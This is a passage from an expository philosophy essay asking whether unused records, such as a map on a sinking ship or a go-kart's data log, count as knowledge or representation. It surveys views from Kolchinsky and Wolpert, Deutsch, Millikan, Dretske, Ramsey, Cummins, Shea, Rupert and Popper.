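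Knowledge can make people more flexible, as they usually expect, but it can also make them more dependent on particular facts about the world. Flint imagines a young adult from a community without technology who struggles to find food, housing and health care in the modern world until a stranger teaches him to use a search engine. He can then pursue many more goals, but he now depends on search engines giving true answers. He would do worse than before in any world where they exist and give false ones, and there are far more ways for a search engine to be wrong than to be right.

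Fragility alone is not knowledge, because a computer that had settled on the wrong sector would be just as sensitive to where the satellite was. The successful computer differs in that the one arrangement in which it does well is the actual one. An unread log can neither improve performance nor put it at risk, so the go-kart would drive just as well if its recorder stored only errors.

### Information that helps a system persist

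To score the swap test, someone has to decide what the system is supposed to be good at. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to avoid that decision by measuring whether the system continues to exist. They call any correlation between a system and its environment "syntactic information", and the part the system needs to maintain itself "semantic information".

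Let *X*₀ and *Y*₀ be the states of the system and the environment at the start, and let *X*_τ be the state of the system after a time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the system's "viability" as its negative entropy:

V(*X*_τ) = −H(*X*_τ) = Σ *p*(*x*_τ) log₂ *p*(*x*_τ).

The reasoning is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If its entropy is high, it could be in almost any arrangement, so it is probably not in one of the few in which it is alive.

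The next step is to scramble the correlation between system and environment while keeping the same systems and the same environments:

*p*(*x*₀, *y*₀) → *p*(*x*₀) *p*(*y*₀).

Both versions then run for the time τ, and the value of the information is the difference in viability:

ΔV = V(*X*_τ, unscrambled) − V(*X*_τ, scrambled).

Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. Scrambling puts each bird in a random forest with its memories intact. The memories no longer match the hiding places, so more birds starve within the year, which means the information has a high value. Moving rocks between fields does not make them crumble any faster, so the information in a rock has very little value. The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, like the kart with the wiring fault.

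This difference does not reveal *which* bits matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits about its environment that contribute nothing to its survival. To separate them, they consider partial scramblings. A function φ lumps some states of the environment together, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that can remain without changing the viability:

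S = min over φ of I(*X*₀; φ(*Y*₀)), where V(*X*_τ) stays the same.

In this example, S is 1 bit out of 1,001.

They also simulated an agent in a row of five squares, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It dies if it goes without food for too long. But it can eat from a neighboring square, so if the food is in the middle three squares, it can eat immediately, regardless of where it believes the food is. It only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or close by. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives an entropy of about 1.37 bits. The remaining 0.95 bits are accurate but make no difference to survival.

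When viability is measured as negative entropy, the go-kart's log does not always resemble the 1,000 useless bits, although one would expect it to. Suppose a kart with a perfect recorder has logged one bend, which was equally likely to go left or right, and logs the same bend again on its next lap. The two entries always agree, so together they have an entropy of one bit. If someone scrambles the first entry before the second lap, the entries agree only half the time, and their entropy is two bits. The scrambling lowers the kart's "viability" by one bit, although the kart is no closer to breaking down.

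Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that negative entropy has drawbacks and mention other possible measures, such as the probability that the system can still maintain itself. If the log doesn't affect whether the kart keeps running, it has zero semantic information by this measure, as one would expect. But the planning kart's picture of the road may also score zero. If bumping into a wall does no lasting damage, a kart that steers well lasts no longer than one that steers badly.

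Survival is therefore too narrow a goal for a general definition of knowledge. In response to a similar worry, Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that a system has to exist to achieve almost anything else. That makes survival a reasonable minimum, but much of what people know has no bearing on how long they live. The scientist also has to choose the boundary of the system, the length of time and the range of starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choices that maximize semantic information, which might automatically identify the agents in a physical system, but they leave this to future work.

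### Information that preserves itself

The physicist David Deutsch also connects knowledge with persistence, but in his account the information itself persists. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes describing the world in terms of which transformations the laws of nature allow and which they forbid. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst.

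On this theory, a physical object can carry information if it has at least two states, the laws of nature allow every rearrangement of those states, and it is possible to copy what it stores to any other medium with enough room. Deutsch and Marletto (2014) define this in *Constructor Theory of Information* without using probability, so the test can be applied to a single drive. The recording computer's drive passes even if nobody ever copies its files, because "possible" only means that no law of nature forbids the transformation. A drive full of random bits also passes, because the test is about what one could do with the bits and not what they depict.

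Knowledge has to meet a further condition. Deutsch defines it as information that, once it exists physically "in a suitable environment", tends to cause itself to remain there. He illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved as a monument by replacing each plank that decayed. Over the generations, the planks, the scroll with the ship's plan and the citizens who did the repairs could all be replaced. What lasted was the information about the ship's shape, together with the ideas that made each generation want to go on repairing it. Genes are another example, since they cause an organism to make more copies of them. (Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that knowledge needs no knower.)

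The camera files last until the shredder destroys them, but not because of what they depict. If someone replaced the picture of the visitor with a different one, the drive would store it just as well. A random sequence put in place of a vital gene, however, would probably kill the organism and disappear with it. So the recording is information but not knowledge. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, describes a related contrast. Some machines perform different tasks depending on the contents of an attached information medium, and she calls those contents "information with causal power". A kart that only writes to its drive is not such a machine, but it would be if it steered by its log.

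Tying knowledge to its own survival seems strange. If the visitor slipped on the doorstep in an amusing way and thousands of people copied the video, the files would come closer to being knowledge, although the copies would show nothing more about the visitor than the original did. A false rumor might also keep itself going. Deutsch says that knowledge survives criticism and testing. Those would eliminate many rumors, but not the ones that nobody criticizes or tests.

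The phrase "in a suitable environment" also affects whether the map on the ship counts as knowledge. An accurate map tends to last among sailors, because they keep it, copy it and correct the copies, but it dissolves at the bottom of the sea. One could say that the map stopped being knowledge when sailors lost it, or that it remained knowledge because it *would* have lasted among them.

### The map on the sunken ship

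Flint gave up the action-based definition because of this map. His argument has three premises:

1. If knowledge is what makes effective action depend on how the world is, then a record on which no action ever depends is not knowledge.
2. The ship sinks before anyone shares or uses the map, so no action ever depends on it.
3. The map is knowledge.

It follows that the definition is wrong.

Someone could object that the second premise is false while the mapmaker is still drawing, because drawing is an action. If an experimenter swapped the coastline when the map was half finished, the two halves would not fit together, and the map would be worse than if he had started on the new coast. The swap test would then detect something. Once the map is finished, though, swapping the coastline would change nothing that anyone on board does before the ship sinks.

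The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Flint defends it by saying that we could board the ship and watch someone draw an accurate map, and that it would be strange to deny that this is knowledge just because nobody later used it. Adding a second ship strengthens the point. At noon the two ships have identical maps and crews, and at midnight a storm sinks one while the other sails home by its map. If knowledge requires actual use, only the surviving ship had knowledge on board at noon, although no examination at noon could have revealed any difference between the ships. Flint wanted a definition that someone could apply by looking inside a machine, and such a definition cannot depend on what happens later.

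Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure applies to a whole range of possible voyages, but it agrees with the action-based definition about the doomed ship, so the same objection applies to it. Suppose there are eight equally likely coastlines, and every ship has a perfect map of its own coast, which is 3 bits of information. Half of the ships are heading into a storm that will sink them whatever they do, and the other half will stay afloat only if their maps are right. If viability is the chance of staying afloat, an experimenter could shuffle the maps among the doomed ships without lowering viability, but not among the others. The semantic information is therefore 1.5 bits, all of it from the ships that the maps can save. If every voyage in the range ends in the storm, the semantic information is zero.

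One of Flint's readers replied that the same reasoning would show that the data-recording go-kart has knowledge. We could take out its drive and see that the recordings are accurate, and it would be just as strange to deny that they are knowledge only because nobody used them. The reader concluded that Flint was using "containing knowledge" in two senses. In the first, a region can contain knowledge whether or not any agent has access to it, so both the map and the log qualify. The second depends on how easily a given agent can extract the knowledge, and the kart can extract nothing from its log. The reader granted that the map takes less computation to use than the log, but thought this was a separate matter.

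The reply is right that one can't count the map as knowledge because an outsider could read it and then dismiss the log because the kart can't read it. But the two still differ, because the ship's own crew could have steered by the map on any day before the storm, while the kart's program has no way to read its drive. If the question is what the holder of a record could do with it, the map is knowledge and the log is not, in a single sense of the word.

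Another reader, Charlie Steiner, suggested in reply to Flint why people are so sure about the map. We expect the agents around a map to be able to read it, so we count it as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. Predicting when people will do this requires modelling who nearby might read the object, and the atoms of the map alone are not always enough. This explains the intuition behind the third premise without showing that it is mistaken. It may also explain why the premise feels less certain in other cases. Nearly everyone can look at a photograph, but raw readings from a go-kart's sensors have few obvious readers. A map in a private notation that only its dead author understood would be somewhere in between.

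### Knowledge relative to an agent

If the map is knowledge because someone could read it, a definition of knowledge could include potential readers. One reply to Flint proposes that a region *R* contains knowledge about *X*, accessible to an agent *A*, to the extent that *A* can make its behavior depend on *X* by observing *R* rather than *X* itself. Here *R* could be the parchment, *X* the shape of the coast and *A* the helmsman.

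The reply first defines what it means for the helmsman to use the map. Changing the map must change how he steers. Steering by the map must also let him achieve some goal, such as reaching a certain village on time, in more circumstances than he otherwise would. Two more conditions ensure that the map helps him by standing in for the coast. Seeing the whole coastline should help him a lot if he doesn't have the map, but only a little if he does.

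Suppose there are a hundred combinations of coastline and weather, and the helmsman reaches the village on time in 90 of them with the map and 30 without it. If he could also see the whole coastline, he would succeed in 92 with the map and 91 without it. Seeing the coast adds little once he has the map, so he is using the map's knowledge about the coast. If he had a note about how to trim the sails instead of the map, he would succeed in 50, and seeing the coastline as well would raise that to 95. The note is useful, but it does not replace a view of the coast, so it fails the test for knowledge about the coast.

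The case of the doomed ship requires a weaker condition, because the helmsman could use the map but never does. The reply tentatively suggests that the map contains knowledge accessible to him if one could get him to use it "without much change" to him or to the map. If the map is in a locker, someone only has to hand it to him. By this standard, 10,000 hours of video filmed from ships also contain knowledge about the coast, but less of it, because the helmsman would have to watch for a very long time before he could use it to steer.

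This definition has an acknowledged but unsolved problem. If the helmsman is on the other side of the world and has no interest in this coast, handing him the map will not make him use it, and giving him a different goal might count as a large change to him.

Another reader, who posts as johnswentworth, described to Flint a model that suggests a way around this. He treats a lack of information as a limit on what an agent can do. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. If there are two treatments, he has only two policies, since all his iron must get one or the other. If someone hands him a paper whose symbols vary with the iron's composition, and he can act on the symbols, he has four policies, including two that treat the kinds differently. He has these policies whether or not he wants to follow them. The distant helmsman's map likewise adds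 to the courses he could steer, so we need not change his goals to say that it gives him knowledge.

In *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, the philosopher Stephen Hetherington similarly argues that all knowledge, including knowledge that something is true, is knowledge of how to act. On a view like this, someone who knows the date of a battle can, for instance, answer a question about it, and has that ability even if nobody ever asks.

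### How much change "possible" may allow

Defining knowledge by possible rather than actual use answers the argument from the doomed ship, because what the crew could do with a map at noon does not depend on whether the storm is certain to kill them by midnight. But whether a record counts as knowledge then depends on what one may change about the situation when deciding whether an agent "could" have used it.

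If any change is allowed, far too much will count as knowledge. An engineer could rewrite the go-kart's steering program to read its log, and with enough changes even a toaster could become a machine that steers by the log. If no change is allowed, there is exactly one thing the bumping kart will do in any given situation, because its program is fixed. The same may be true of a planning kart, or even a person, described in enough physical detail. "Could have used it" then means no more than "did use it", and the sunken map is a counterexample again.

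A sensible restriction is that whoever alters the agent must choose the alteration before learning what the coast or the record looks like. This allows lessons in chart-reading, because the same lessons work for every coast. If someone encrypted the chart with a one-time pad and destroyed the pad, the restriction forbids giving the helmsman a copy, because the copy would supply something that the record lacks. The restriction stops people from supplying the knowledge through the alteration, but it does not limit how large the alteration may be. The kart's log still passes, because a single new program could read the log of any track.

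It seems more natural to allow changes in a system's circumstances but not its construction. One may give the helmsman the map, send him to a different coast, or offer him money to reach the village. One may click on a file in the recording computer if a viewer is already installed, but not install one. One may put the go-kart on any track, but not rewrite its steering program. On this version, the map on the ship is knowledge for the helmsman, and the go-kart's log is not knowledge for the kart. The vacuum's model of human psychology is knowledge for the vacuum if some situation or command would make the model affect what the vacuum does, even if that situation never arises. This seems to be roughly what an owner would want to know before deciding whether to switch the vacuum off.

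The distinction is harder to draw for anything that learns, since its circumstances can change its construction. A helmsman who has never seen a chart can learn to read one in a few weeks from an ordinary teacher. A vacuum that has only stored its video may have a learning program that could, if run overnight, turn the footage into a model of human psychology. Whether the footage is already knowledge for the vacuum then depends on how much time for learning is allowed.

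Defining knowledge by possible use therefore requires at least a boundary around the agent, a list of permitted changes and a time limit, the sort of choices Flint had hoped to avoid. Flint ended his post by saying we should be able to recognize knowledge that accumulates but is never used, or else understand why we can't. We can recognize the map on the sinking ship as knowledge under this definition, but only after we decide who is on board and what they can do.

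## Whether a representation needs something that uses it

A record can represent something without being knowledge of it. A map that puts the harbor on the wrong side of a headland still represents the coast, but incorrectly, so it doesn't give anyone knowledge of where the harbor is. Mutual information doesn't measure such errors, because a record that is reliably wrong carries as many bits as one that is reliably right. Many philosophers think that use makes error possible, so a state can be wrong only if something relies on it or ought to. If they are right, it is doubtful that a recording nobody relies on represents anything.

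### How a state can be wrong

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difficulty with a deliberately crude theory, which nobody has ever held, that a photograph represents whatever caused it. Suppose a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb produce the same picture. On this theory, the picture means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", which is true in both cases. Every other possible cause adds another "or" to the meaning, so the picture can never be wrong. Likewise, if a scratched lens put a dark figure into the recording computer's pictures of an empty yard, the figure would mean "a person or a scratch", and the pictures would be accurate.

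The amount of information a state carries does not determine how well a person can use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes with a person wearing none. Their visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are, but the person with the glasses may reach left for an object on the right.

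An error seems to involve three things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing along a street for a cat. The three things are the person's brain state, the newspaper, which the philosopher Robert Cummins calls the *target*, and the content, which is a cat. The person is wrong because the content does not fit the target. A correlation relates only two things, such as the bits on a drive and the scene in front of a lens, so something else has to determine what the bits ought to match.

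One could say that a state is wrong when conditions are not normal. The number of rings in a tree stump gives the tree's age if the climate was normal, but after severe droughts and fires there may be fewer rings than years. But someone then has to decide which climate counts as normal, and nothing in the tree reads the rings. The most popular way to avoid an arbitrary choice is teleosemantics, which derives content from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics treats a false representation as much the same kind of failure.

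### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan published the first full version of teleosemantics in 1984. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, the part of a system or the outside reader that uses it. When a monkey gives an alarm call, the monkeys that respond to it are the consumers. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), their behavior determines what the call means. If they take cover in a way that helps them survive only when an eagle is overhead, the call means that there is an eagle.

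Bees provide a more detailed example, which Millikan also uses in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. A bee that has found nectar dances at a certain angle, and the watching bees fly off in a direction that depends on that angle. Rotating the dance by 20 degrees shifts their direction by 20 degrees. Natural selection preserved this response because it often led bees to nectar. The content of a dance is therefore that there is nectar in the direction this response sends the watchers, and the dance is wrong if there is none there.

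Millikan insists that proper use determines content, not actual use. A bee's dance keeps its meaning even if the wind scatters the watching bees before they can react. A thing can have a function that it never performs. For example, a sperm cell's function is to fertilize an egg, although very few ever do. Her view therefore lets unused records count as representations much more readily than the phrase "use-based" suggests. She requires a consumer that natural selection or learning has designed to read things of that kind by a definite rule.

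The go-kart's log does not meet that requirement within the kart, because the kart's steering program has no rule for reading it. The vacuum's video meets the requirement if the vacuum has a program whose function is to turn video into a model of the family. That program is a consumer of the video even if the model never affects where the vacuum cleans.

### Dretske's recruited indicators

Fred Dretske, who had tied knowledge to information in an earlier book, was more interested in how a state comes to control behavior. By the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's definition, a state indicates something if it makes that thing more probable. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that an indicator becomes a representation when learning gives it control over some movement *because of what it indicates*. It then has the function of indicating that thing.

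Suppose a robot vacuum has a sensor unit that switches on near stairs but at first has no connection to the brakes. Whenever the vacuum falls, a learning program connects the brakes more strongly to whichever units were on just before. After a few falls, the stair unit stops the vacuum in time. It controls the brakes because it indicated stairs, so by Dretske's standard it now represents stairs. If a black rug later switches it on, it misrepresents the rug as stairs. If a technician had wired the unit to the brakes at random, the vacuum might behave the same way, but what the unit indicates would not explain why it controls the brakes.

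Dretske wanted content to explain behavior, and he knew that a state can have both content and effects without its content explaining those effects. A soprano may shatter a glass by singing a word, but a different word at the same pitch and volume would have shattered it too, so the word's meaning doesn't explain why the glass broke.

Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, calls theories like Dretske's backward-looking because they base content on an agent's evolutionary or learning history. He argues that it is hard for such theories to assign definite contents while also allowing for misrepresentation. If the vacuum had encountered a few black rugs during training, it would be unclear whether the unit had acquired the function of indicating stairs or "stairs or a black rug". If its function were the latter, the unit would not be misrepresenting the rug when it responded to one.

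The recording computer's files indicate who came to the house at least as well as the stair unit indicates stairs. But no learning process connects the files to anything the computer does, so they do not represent visitors in the way Dretske thought beliefs represent the world.

### Ramsey's job description

A theory of content explains what a representation is about, but Ramsey (2007) argues in *Representation Reconsidered* that it does not explain how a physical state functions as one. He calls the task of explaining this the job-description challenge. In his view, many of the states that neuroscientists and neural network researchers call representations do not meet the challenge, because they only respond reliably to a stimulus and then affect other states, as relays do. A state that serves as part of a model or simulation does meet it, because it has to stand in for part of what the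 system is modeling.

Ramsey compares cars on an S-shaped road. One has a rod that, when pushed inward, turns the steering wheel the opposite way. Another has a rudder that moves along a groove and turns the front wheels to match. The rod only transmits a push, but the groove has to have the same shape as the road, and the car steers by the groove instead of the road.

The car with the rod resembles Flint's bumping go-kart. If the kart had a recorder, its log might describe the track more accurately than the groove describes the road, but the kart would not use the log to steer. Even if the log met some theory's requirements for content, it would still fail Ramsey's test inside the kart.

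### Whether a designer's purpose can replace a consumer

Unlike a tree, the recording computer has a designer. *Explaining Behavior* distinguishes natural representations from instruments such as fuel gauges. The needle of a gauge depends on the fuel level regardless of what anyone intends, but people give it the function of showing that level. If the needle sticks, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, even if the driver never looks at it. Likewise, the camera files have the function of showing the yard, so the dark figure caused by the scratched lens is an error, and the files represent the yard even if nobody opens them.

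Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, also allows deliberate design to give a system a function. In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, a commentary on Shea's book, Rupert (2021) notes that Shea mostly leaves such cases aside. A designer's intention must already be about something, so it cannot explain how anything came to have content in the first place.

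That matters for a theory of minds but less for a theory of camera files, whose content may well depend on what people intend. It also means identical files can have different contents. Suppose a manufacturer runs the same camera for a month only to test how quickly the drive wears out. The pictures might match the owner's bit for bit, but nobody meant them to show a yard, so the scratch does not make them fail at anything.

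Even the owner's case involves a potential consumer. She wants pictures that somebody could look at, so the files represent the yard for her and for anyone she shows them to. Her purpose does not make them represent anything for the computer.

### Content that a system cannot yet exploit

Millikan and Dretske both derive content from a history of use. Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, argue that such theories miss something that cognitive science needs. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system holding it cannot currently exploit. Their argument has five steps:

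1. A representation can have unexploited content.
2. A system can learn to exploit this content, and the fact that the content was already there helps to explain the system's new ability.
3. Any theory of content that is to support explanations in cognitive science must therefore allow for unexploited content.
4. Use-based theories derive content from functions, and so from what systems have used their representations to do. Nothing has yet used unexploited content, so on these theories it does not exist.
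5. Use-based theories therefore cannot support explanations in cognitive science.

Ten years earlier, Cummins (1996), in *More about Error*, distinguished what a scheme of representation can express from what a particular system can do with it. In one of his examples, Galileo drew time as a vertical length and velocity as a horizontal one, so that areas represented distances. If a body accelerates steadily from rest to 10 meters per second in 4 seconds, the diagram is a right triangle whose area, ½ × 4 × 10 = 20, is the distance in meters. If the acceleration varies, one side of the triangle is curved. The area still represents the distance, but according to Cummins the geometry of the day had no way to compare such an area with others. These diagrams therefore represented distances that Galileo could not extract from them.

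Cummins concludes that a system can improve by acquiring a more expressive representational scheme, by exploiting its existing scheme better, or by making fewer mistakes in reasoning. If a representation gains content only when a system learns to exploit it, better exploitation is hard to distinguish from a more expressive scheme.

### A map that a robot can only partly read

Suppose a delivery robot has drawn a map of a building by tracking its own wheels. Two routes lead from the loading bay to the laboratory. One has two 130-meter corridors that meet at a corner. The other has three corridors of 30, 40 and 30 meters in a straight line. The robot's route program reads from the map only which corridors join, and it picks the route with the fewest corridors, so the robot always travels 260 meters when it could travel 100.

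The lengths on the map are accurate. Printed at a scale of one centimeter to ten meters, the long route would measure 26 centimeters and the short one 10. But the robot would drive exactly as before if someone changed the corridor lengths on the map without changing the junctions.

An engineer then changes the program so that it adds up lengths. On its next delivery the robot takes the 100-meter route, although it has measured nothing new and its map is the same. A second robot has a map with the same junctions but arbitrary lengths, like a subway diagram. The two robots drove identically before the update, but afterwards only the first can be relied on to find the shortest route. Both had used their maps in the same way and received the same update, so the difference must come from the maps. Cummins and colleagues can say that the first map already represented the distances correctly.

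The upgraded robot still does not use everything on its map. The two routes enclose a triangular courtyard with a base of 100 meters and a height of 120 meters, so its area is 6,000 square meters. Anyone who knows how to find the area of a triangle could work this out from the map, but the robot has no program for calculating areas.

### Replies from use-based theorists

Millikan's review is a reply to Cummins's 1996 book, but its main objection also applies to the later argument. In the book, a representation represents everything that shares its structure. But without a rule for reading it, a structure matches far too many things. The robot's 26 and 10 could equally be the prices of two lunches. Cummins relies on the target to determine which match counts. Millikan answers with Cummins's own example of a chess program, which stores a pattern as its record of the current board. Under a suitable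 rule, the same pattern could depict any position. Even if we know that it should depict the current board, we can't tell whether it does so correctly unless we also know how the rest of the program is designed to read it.

This is a good objection to the idea that shared structure is enough for representation. It is less effective against the robot's map, because the mapping program stored every corridor at the same scale, which is an obvious rule that does not come from any consumer. But then the producer determines the content, through a causal connection between the corridors and the map. Cummins and colleagues might not welcome this defense, because they suspect that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly by confusing representation with indication.

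A use-based theorist could also appeal to proper functions again. A young animal's mechanism for reading some signal may not have matured yet. If the same mechanism helped the animal's ancestors by reading such signals, the signal can have content for the animal before the animal can react to it. However, nothing in the robot's history read lengths until the engineer changed the program, so the theorist has to deny that the lengths represented anything before the update and explain the robot's new ability in some other way.

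### Shea's exploitable relations

Shea points out that structural correspondences are everywhere. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The Survey of India was still a great achievement, because it produced sheets of paper on which the distance between two points, a relation people readily notice, corresponds to the distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

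Shea calls a correspondence exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the parts of the representation, and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the tasks the system has the function of performing. The correspondence gives rise to content if it also directly helps to explain how the system performs those tasks. In that case, if *V* is the relation between two parts *v*₁ and *v*₂ of the representation, and *H* is the corresponding relation between two things *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the world, then *V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) represents *H*(*x*₁, *x*₂).

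Rats have brain cells that each fire when the rat is at a particular place. With experience, cells for neighboring places start to activate one another, and rats use these links to find short routes to food, so a link between two cells represents that their places are close together. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so the ranking represents nothing.

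Whether a system exploits a correspondence can also depend on the rest of the machine. Cummins described a driverless car much like Ramsey's car with the groove. A pin runs along a slit in a card and steers the wheels, and the card moves as the car does. If the slit has the right shape and the car starts in the right place, the car gets through the track. Shea thinks distances along the card can represent distances along the track. But if the car constantly detected where it was and moved the pin accordingly, it would no longer exploit the correspondence, though the card would be the same.

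The lengths on the delivery robot's map do not meet Shea's first condition until the update. Before that, they are at most *potentially exploitable*, Shea's term for when a system can readily adjust to use a correspondence. He grants that having many such correspondences may be important to a system, but adds that potential exploitability comes in degrees and may not be well defined. Potential exploitability is enough to explain the robot's new ability without appealing to unexploited content. The first map already had a useful correspondence with the building, which the second lacked, and the update turned that correspondence into content.

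The two explanations differ on when a map is wrong. Suppose a worn wheel had made the robot store both long corridors at half their true length. On Cummins's view, the map was wrong about them from the day the robot drew it. On Shea's account, exploitation of the lengths can make the map wrong about them only after the update, so the map would become wrong overnight without changing. (Shea offers his conditions as sufficient for content, so the map could in principle get its content from another source.) Cummins's verdict seems more natural, since an engineer who inspected the map before the update would call it inaccurate. But the engineer can read lengths off the map, so her judgment may show only that it misrepresented the corridors to her.

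### Content without success

Shea's theory explains content by its contribution to successful behavior. Rupert objects that cognitive science does not try to explain success. People who have read a page give answers about it that correlate with the text far more than they would by chance, and researchers want to know what produces the correlation, whether or not the answers earn a good grade. Meteorologists likewise study hurricanes and sunny days without explaining them as bad or good.

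In many cases it is hard to say what success would be. For example, some people have the delusion that they are dead. Others refuse fudge shaped like feces even though they know it is fudge. People shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Rupert expects explanations of much of this behavior to involve representations. One could measure success by a person's own goals, but goals already have content. Biological needs such as food and shelter avoid this problem, but Rupert sees no direct link between them and the doodles on his notebook.

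He suggests treating the question statistically. For example, a researcher could ask whether the strength of the past correlation between some internal unit and Pat's presence helps predict whether a person greets Pat. Evolution, learning and past causal contact might each explain part of the variation in behavior.

Despite its subtitle, the paper gives little support to the claim that the recording computer represents anything. Rupert describes representations as structures that directly or indirectly help to produce behavior, and a recording that never affects behavior accounts for none of the variation in it. He drops the requirement that a representation contribute to success, but still requires it to contribute to behavior. On his view, a robot's map could have content even if it always sent the robot the wrong way.

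### Use and usability in four disciplines

Philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists often mean different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues separate four features that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and something actually uses it. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is usually not useful, even if its brain could easily read it. Knowing what an object is would be useful, but the signals that leave the retina carry this information in a form that needs a lot more processing.

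They then distinguish three levels at which researchers work:

- At level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. This is common in machine learning, and it implies that a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- At level 2, the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both.
- At level 3, the state must affect behavior or some other part of the system.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they say that even they may not agree on one concept of representation.

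Usability depends on the reader. A person's brain can work out what they are looking at from the retina's signals, but an eavesdropper with less computing power cannot. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for people who have the key and the means to decrypt it. The information must also be able to reach whatever would use it, so the go-kart's log is not usable by the kart, even if its format is tidy.

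Learning is a problem for level 3, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may memorize the sound of a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The phrase does not help them reply to anyone until they learn the language. This case is very close to unexploited content, and Baker and colleagues recommend level 2 for studying it.

An outsider can also use a state without regard to its content. A security system might use a pattern of brain activity as a password, whatever the pattern represents for the brain. If someone used the camera files to generate random numbers, the numbers would depend on every stored bit, but the person would not be using the files as pictures of visitors.

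In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. The answers varied widely, but nobody published at a higher level than the one at which they thought. Baker and colleagues conclude that researchers who seem to disagree about what representations are may only be using different tools for different purposes. That is plausible for a neuroscientist who looks for correlations and an engineer who wants to reuse part of a network, but it does not settle the dispute about the robot's map, because both sides want to explain the same new ability.

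### Which records count as representations

Few of these theories require that anyone use each record. For Millikan, it is enough that the crew of the sinking ship learned to read charts from other maps. Shea's conditions probably also cover the new map, because distances on charts explain how sailors in general find their way. How strict Ramsey's test is depends on whether a state must be doing its job or only have one.

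| What makes something a representation | Unused: the map on the sinking ship | Unreachable: the go-kart's log, for the kart | Unreadable: an encrypted camera file, key lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries information (level 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except under a one-time pad |
| It shares a structure with something (Cummins) | Yes | Yes | Depends on which mappings count |
| It is useful and usable (level 2) | Yes | No | No |
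| A consumer is designed to read it (Millikan) | Yes | No | Probably |
| Learning recruited it to control behavior (Dretske) | Only through people's purposes | No | Only through people's purposes |
| It works as a stand-in (Ramsey) | Only if having the job is enough | No | No |
| A system exploits its relation to the world (Shea) | Probably | No | No |
| It helps to produce behavior (Rupert) | Only if the use of similar maps counts | No | No |

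The answers for the log change if an engineer built the recorder to study the track. She is then the consumer, and on Millikan's view the log represents the track for her even if she never plugs in the drive. The same is true of the recording computer's owner, whether or not the computer can open its own files.

On Millikan's account, the encrypted file is still a picture of the visitor in the red coat after the key is lost. The camera and the encryption program produced the file so that a viewer could decrypt and display it, and losing the key does not change that history, just as a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. This seems to hold even if the file was encrypted with a one-time pad, in which case it would carry no information about her.

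## Popper's case for knowledge without a knower

A picture that nobody can decrypt may still be a picture of the visitor, but it sounds odd to call it knowledge when nobody knows what it shows. Karl Popper thought that knowledge does not need a knower. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture published in 1968, he argues that a printed table can contain knowledge even if nobody ever reads it.

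### Three worlds and two senses of knowledge

Popper divides what exists into three "worlds". The first contains physical objects, the second contains states of mind, and the third contains the contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments, works of art and the contents of library books. The third world resembles Plato's realm of ideas, but people made it, it changes, and it includes false theories as well as true ones.

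He also distinguishes two senses of "knowledge". In the subjective sense, knowledge is a state of mind or a disposition to behave in some way under some condition, even if that condition never occurs. "I know you are trying to provoke me" uses this sense. In the objective sense, knowledge consists of the theories, problems and arguments themselves. An examiner uses this sense when certifying that a thesis contributes to knowledge.

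Logical relations between theories support Popper's distinction better than ordinary usage does. The claim that Kant influenced the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer is at least partly about what went on in Brouwer's mind, but the claim that Brouwer's thoughts are incompatible with Bertrand Russell's is only about the content of the two men's thoughts. Two theories can contradict each other for a century before anyone notices, so the contradiction can't be a state of anyone's mind.

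Objective knowledge doesn't have to be true. Popper says that almost every book contains it, "true or false, useful or useless". This standard is much easier to meet than that of knowledge in the traditional sense, which requires truth. If the recording computer's files contain objective knowledge, they would still contain it if a scratch on the lens made them inaccurate.

### Nests, logarithm tables and dead civilizations

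Popper disagrees with people who feel that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it. He replies that a wasps' nest is still a nest after the wasps have left, and that a bird's nest is a nest even if no bird ever lived in it.

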